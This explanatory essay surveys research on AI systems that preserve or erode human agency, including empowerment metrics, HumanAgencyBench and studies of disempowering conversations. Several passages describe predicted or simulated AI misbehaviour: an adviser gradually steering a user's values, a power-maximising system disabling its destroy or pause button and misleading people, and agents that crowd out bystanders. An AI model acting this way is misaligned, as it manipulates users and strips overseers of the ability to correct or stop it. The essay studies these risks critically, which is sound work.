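Written rules, better prompts and warning lights help people supervise an AI system from outside. Developers can also train the system itself to leave people better able to judge and choose, for instance by asking what they want, correcting their mistakes or stopping before an important decision. One reason for such training is that a system can obey every instruction, including an instruction to stop, and still do harm.

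### How an obedient system can weaken people

AI safety researchers often aim for systems that do what people intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, object that this treats people's intentions as fixed, when an AI system can change them. A system rewarded for satisfying people may do better if their wishes become simpler and more predictable, because simple wishes are easier to satisfy. It could push people in that direction without disobeying anyone or trying to gain power.

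Suppose a recruiter asks an AI assistant for shortlists. It recommends applicants from large firms because she accepts those most often. She sees fewer applicants from elsewhere, and after a year she sees a large-firm background as part of being a good applicant. The assistant would stop immediately if she told it to, but the shortlists look better to her every month, so she has no reason to stop it. She would probably also say she feels in charge. Mitelut and colleagues review psychological research in which people felt they had caused events they hadn't, and conclude that feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control.

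Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person choosing repeatedly among four options that were equally rewarding in the long run. Random outside influences made the value of each option drift, but the person kept using all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an AI adviser that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most. Each recommendation slightly raised that option's value. These nudges were only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet one option eventually crowded out the rest. This happened because random influences partly cancel out, while the adviser kept favouring the option that was already ahead. The options survived only when the researchers put a hard limit on how far the adviser could change their value.

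The simulation assumes that advice makes people value what it recommends, and that nothing counteracts this effect. Real people get bored, talk to colleagues and sometimes distrust advice because they keep hearing it. So a small, persistent influence could be enough to narrow people's choices, but the simulation isn't evidence that any product has done this.

### Delegation can be a choice

People often hand decisions to others and don't usually feel diminished by it. A recruiter who lets an AI agent arrange her meetings, and spends the time reading applications, may have more influence over what she cares about. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, a report on a workshop of education researchers, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that automating a teacher's task, even without human oversight, can increase the teacher's agency by freeing time for other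 work. If the recruiter would rather not choose between two similar applicants, an assistant that keeps handing the choice back overrides her decision to delegate it.

Mitelut and colleagues accept that people sensibly give up some freedoms in exchange for safety or an easier life. But they ask who would have the right to decide that AI may take over most people's agency, and whether handing over nearly all of it could ever be safe. These are reasonable questions about a wholesale handover, but they don't address ordinary delegation, where giving up some freedom still seems sensible.

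Delegating work is an exercise of agency only while people can tell whether it still serves them and can take the work back if it doesn't. A client who hires an accountant can still look at the accounts, ask a second accountant or go back to doing the work. The manager who bought the hiring office's screening software made a real choice, but staff who arrived later and never learned to rank applications have much less of one, even though they have the same access to the software.

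### Empowerment

To train a system to preserve people's influence, developers need some way to measure it. Many researchers use empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures how much a person's actions can affect what follows. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the resulting state of the world:

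*empowerment = max [H(result) − H(result | actions)]*

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. The first term is how uncertain an observer is about the result before seeing what the person does, and the second is how uncertain the observer remains afterwards. The difference is the amount of uncertainty that the person's actions resolve. "Max" means that the calculation uses whatever mix of actions makes this difference largest.

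Suppose the recruiter can reliably bring about any of four outcomes for an applicant: an interview, a second opinion, a place on the waiting list or a rejection.

*four reliable outcomes: log₂ 4 − 0 = 2 bits*

*an assistant closes off the second opinion and the waiting list: log₂ 2 − 0 = 1 bit*

*all four outcomes still happen, but at random whatever she does: 2 − 2 = 0 bits*

In the last case, the applicants' possible outcomes are just as varied, but she has no influence over them. By the same measure, a flawless off switch lets its user choose between two outcomes, continuing and stopping, so it gives the user at most 1 bit of influence each time, which is less than directing what the system does would take.

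Empowerment is attractive because an assistant doesn't have to guess what someone wants. Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped by blocks in the middle of a small grid, with a robot that could move the blocks. When the robot tried to infer the person's destination from two candidates, the person always got there if the true destination was one of them, but only 55 per cent of the time if it wasn't, because the robot sometimes put a block on the destination. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, although the person took 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6.

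Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot that could change their inputs. The pilots landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent of the time with one whose reward included a rough stand-in for empowerment, mostly because that copilot kept the craft slow and stable enough to steer. But when the researchers gave the empowerment stand-in too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. One would expect this from the mathematics, since a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, unlike a landed one.

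True empowerment is hard to calculate outside small simulations. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use "effective empowerment", which measures how much influence people's actions have, given how they actually behave. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with an assistant trained this way and 69 with one that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also prove that raising effective empowerment guarantees a person some minimum average success, but the proof assumes the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world.

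Effective empowerment counts only actual behaviour, so someone with a settled habit scores much like someone with hardly any options. A recruiter who could choose any of the four outcomes, but rejects 97 per cent of applicants and divides the rest evenly, has an effective empowerment of only about 0.24 bits per applicant. An assistant could raise her score just by making her less predictable.

### An assistant that stops at decision points

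*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong. The method trains an assistant to write only the predictable part and leave the next choice to the person. A second language model estimates the probability of each word in human-written code, and the training example ends where the combined probability falls below a threshold.

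The same rule would work for letters. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the opening "Thank you for applying. We are" has a combined probability of 0.8. If "pleased" and "sorry" are equally likely to come next, either would lower the combined probability to 0.4, below the threshold, so the assistant stops and the recruiter decides.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and a strong alternative. They preferred this assistant 78 per cent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, although it made 38 per cent fewer of them. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The study was small and measured how people liked working with the assistant over a short period, so it can't show whether they understood their programs better.

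The method also treats decisions as important only when they are unpredictable. If the office rejects 97 per cent of applicants, "sorry" lowers the total only to 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 0.78, so the assistant writes the rejection itself. Ellis and colleagues tested the method on code, where predictable text is mostly routine, but in a hiring office the predictable decision may be the one that most needs checking.

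### A measure of long-term human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) measure a person's power by how many different goals they could achieve, now and later, given what they know and how well they choose. Someone who can achieve any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, so the recruiter with four reliable outcomes again has 2 bits.

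Unlike ordinary empowerment, this measure penalises unreliability. Suppose the recruiter has two buttons, each of which produces one of two outcomes on the toss of a coin. Ordinary empowerment gives her 1 bit for the choice of button. This measure, with the settings Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, gives her 0 bits because she can't count on any particular outcome.

The measure also accounts for people's mistakes, so adding options doesn't always raise the score. Under its formula, someone who chooses correctly between two options 88 per cent of the time does best with about six options. Beyond that, the additional mistakes outweigh the benefit of more choice. For a similar reason, the system would sometimes ask for confirmation. In a minimal model with a 10 per cent human error rate, it asks twice before obeying.

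Several people's power has to go into one total. In the simplest case, each person contributes 1 divided by the number of goals they can reliably achieve, and the system tries to keep the sum small. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking one person's last choice away raises their share to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however much the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly for this protection, but it can fail when more people benefit:

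*three people with two options each: ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5*

*one loses their last choice, two now have eight options: 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25*

The second sum is smaller, so the system would prefer it. A right that can be overridden when two other people gain, but not when only one does, is weaker than what most people mean by a right.

Heitzig and Potham have so far tested their approach in a small grid, where a robot learned, in all five training runs, to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go. For more complicated settings they rely on analysis, and some of the behaviour they predict is unwelcome. If the system has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either, it will usually disable the destroy button, because destroying a helpful assistant would permanently reduce people's power. If it rates its own help highly enough,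 it may disable the pause button as well. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour when the truth would leave them less able to achieve their goals.

One proposal for reducing people's dependence on an AI system is to make the system plan as if it had a small chance of later acting at random or even against people. The system would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

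### When more options are not what people want

Empowerment counts differences that nobody cares about. If an assistant lets the recruiter send each letter in any of 64 typefaces, that choice adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits, three times the 2 bits from her choice among the four outcomes. Mitelut and colleagues avoid this by counting only goals that contribute to well-being. Somebody must then judge which goals do, so the assistant again has to guess what is good for people, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

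People also close off options deliberately. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. No one would want an assistant to discourage them. Someone who asks an assistant to block a gambling site until next month also wants fewer options. A system that counts options over a long enough period might accept the gambling block, because the person will have more money and more choices later. Counting over a longer period doesn't resolve the family's case, because they may have fewer options for twenty years and be glad of it. Counting options can't replace asking people what they are trying to do, and Du and colleagues themselves suggest combining empowerment with inference about goals.

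An AI system that helps one person may reduce another's options. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, imagine a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, so that colleagues can't arrange their own work. They trained simulated assistants to help one user on small grids that also contained a bystander. In 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander ended up with less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

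The highest and lowest rates both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96 per cent when the assistant inferred the user's goal and 27 per cent when it maximised the user's empowerment, so the objective mattered a great deal. Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's influence 52 per cent of the time, but the user did worse, and a simulation can't determine how much weight each person deserves.

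AI assistants that each serve their own user can also leave everyone worse off. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary Friday evening on which rival booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users and restaurants respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty, even though each agent has done its job. Training every assistant to empower its own user would not prevent this and might make it worse.

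### Human agency in the developers' guidance

Developers of commercial models describe what they want in words, rather than publishing a formula for human agency, and use those words in training. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that, within limits OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that.

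Faithfulness to a user's instructions can conflict with preserving their agency. If a user asks the model to decide something for them, the instruction is clear, but following it may leave the user less practised at deciding. OpenAI relies on the model's judgement in situations that instructions don't cover, and is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants instead of listing rules. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's choices, including ones Claude wouldn't make, and accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. This is a sensible answer to the point about delegation, but it has the problem that Mitelut and colleagues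 raise, because a year of Claude's advice may also have changed what the person would endorse.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the off switch differently from Heitzig and Potham's proposal. Anthropic wants Claude generally to put safety first when its aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Safety here includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. A model that followed this would not interfere with being paused, even if it calculated that people would be better off with it running.

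### How well assistants support agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that ought to support human agency, using 3,000 messages from simulated users.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money | Helping on the user's own terms |
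| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | Pointing it out unprompted |
| Defer important decisions | Asks for a major life decision and promises to act on it | Leaving the decision with the user |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Asking questions that help the user work it out |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the model's limits |

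Another language model scores each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting for faults. In one test, a student asked for help understanding a statistics problem without being given a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment for the student to try and scored 10. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer outright and scored 0 after deductions of 7, 5, 4 and 2 points.

Overall support for agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, meaning they were the most likely to steer users towards conventional benefits such as money. More capable models and those with more training in following instructions weren't consistently better, so developers can't expect support for agency to improve automatically as models advance. Models have changed a lot since the benchmark appeared in 2025, so its rankings aren't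 a sound basis for choosing one now.

The scores also reflect contestable choices. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question, and a supervisor who already gets too many approval prompts may not welcome more questions. Some people want an AI companion and don't find it disempowering. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements and advise against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. They compared the automated scores with marks that 468 people gave to some of the same replies. But even perfect marking of single replies can't show whether someone who talks to the model every day for a year becomes better or worse at making decisions, and Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of these behaviours.

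*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. Even a low rate can mean many cases across millions of conversations. The study assessed the potential for harm from the text of conversations, so it doesn't show how many people later did something they regretted.

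Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A defender of delegation could say that these users got what they wanted, such as a finished message to a partner instead of questions about what they really felt. But people rate a conversation straight away, before they find out how the message was received. The finding adds to Mitchell and colleagues' worry about training on users' ratings. Such training could reward the behaviour that the developers' own guidance discourages.

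### Whether the training can be relied on

A model may behave well in the situations its developers trained it on and differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is unlike being in the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's results on that test but not on separate audits.

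This suggests that explaining reasons to a model works better than drilling it on examples, which lends some support to how both companies now write their guidance. It is also a reason to be cautious about benchmarks. A developer who trained a model on thousands of messages like those in HumanAgencyBench would probably get a high score but learn little about how the model behaves in a long conversation with someone who is lonely or in a hurry.

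Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of the team that studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since one method can generalize well in a set of experiments even if most training doesn't. Lindsey's statement is the better guide for customers because it covers a wider range of attempts and comes from a company with strong reason to want the training to work.

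Training an AI system to support human agency may be harder than training it to avoid obvious misbehaviour. An evaluator can recognise blackmail or sabotage in a single transcript. But each of the recruiter's shortlists looks reasonable, and the harm is a gradual change in her judgement that no single transcript shows. Developers can't easily reward or penalise an effect they don't observe until months later.

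### Why a disposition and a switch can't replace each other

The hiring office can revoke its agent's password this afternoon and check whether the agent stops, but it has no comparable test for whether the agent will support its staff's judgement in every situation next year. If the training turns out to have worked only in narrow contexts, the office will need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on that training. Such a stop is needed even for a well-meaning system. The off-switch game showed that a confident system may see no benefit in deferring to people, and Heitzig and Potham's pause button shows that even the aim of empowering people can give a system a reason to stay on. Anthropic's instruction to put oversight first is meant to prevent this, but Claude also learns that priority through training.

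An external stop does not make a system ask useful questions, leave decisions open or teach someone how to do a task. Viberg and colleagues report that the researchers at their workshop considered oversight necessary but not sufficient for human agency. The users who gave high ratings to disempowering conversations could have closed the window at any time.

Stopping a system also doesn't undo what people have learned from it. The recruiter might keep choosing applicants from large firms after switching off her assistant. The office could check by having her shortlist some old applications without the assistant and comparing her choices with those she made before she started using it.
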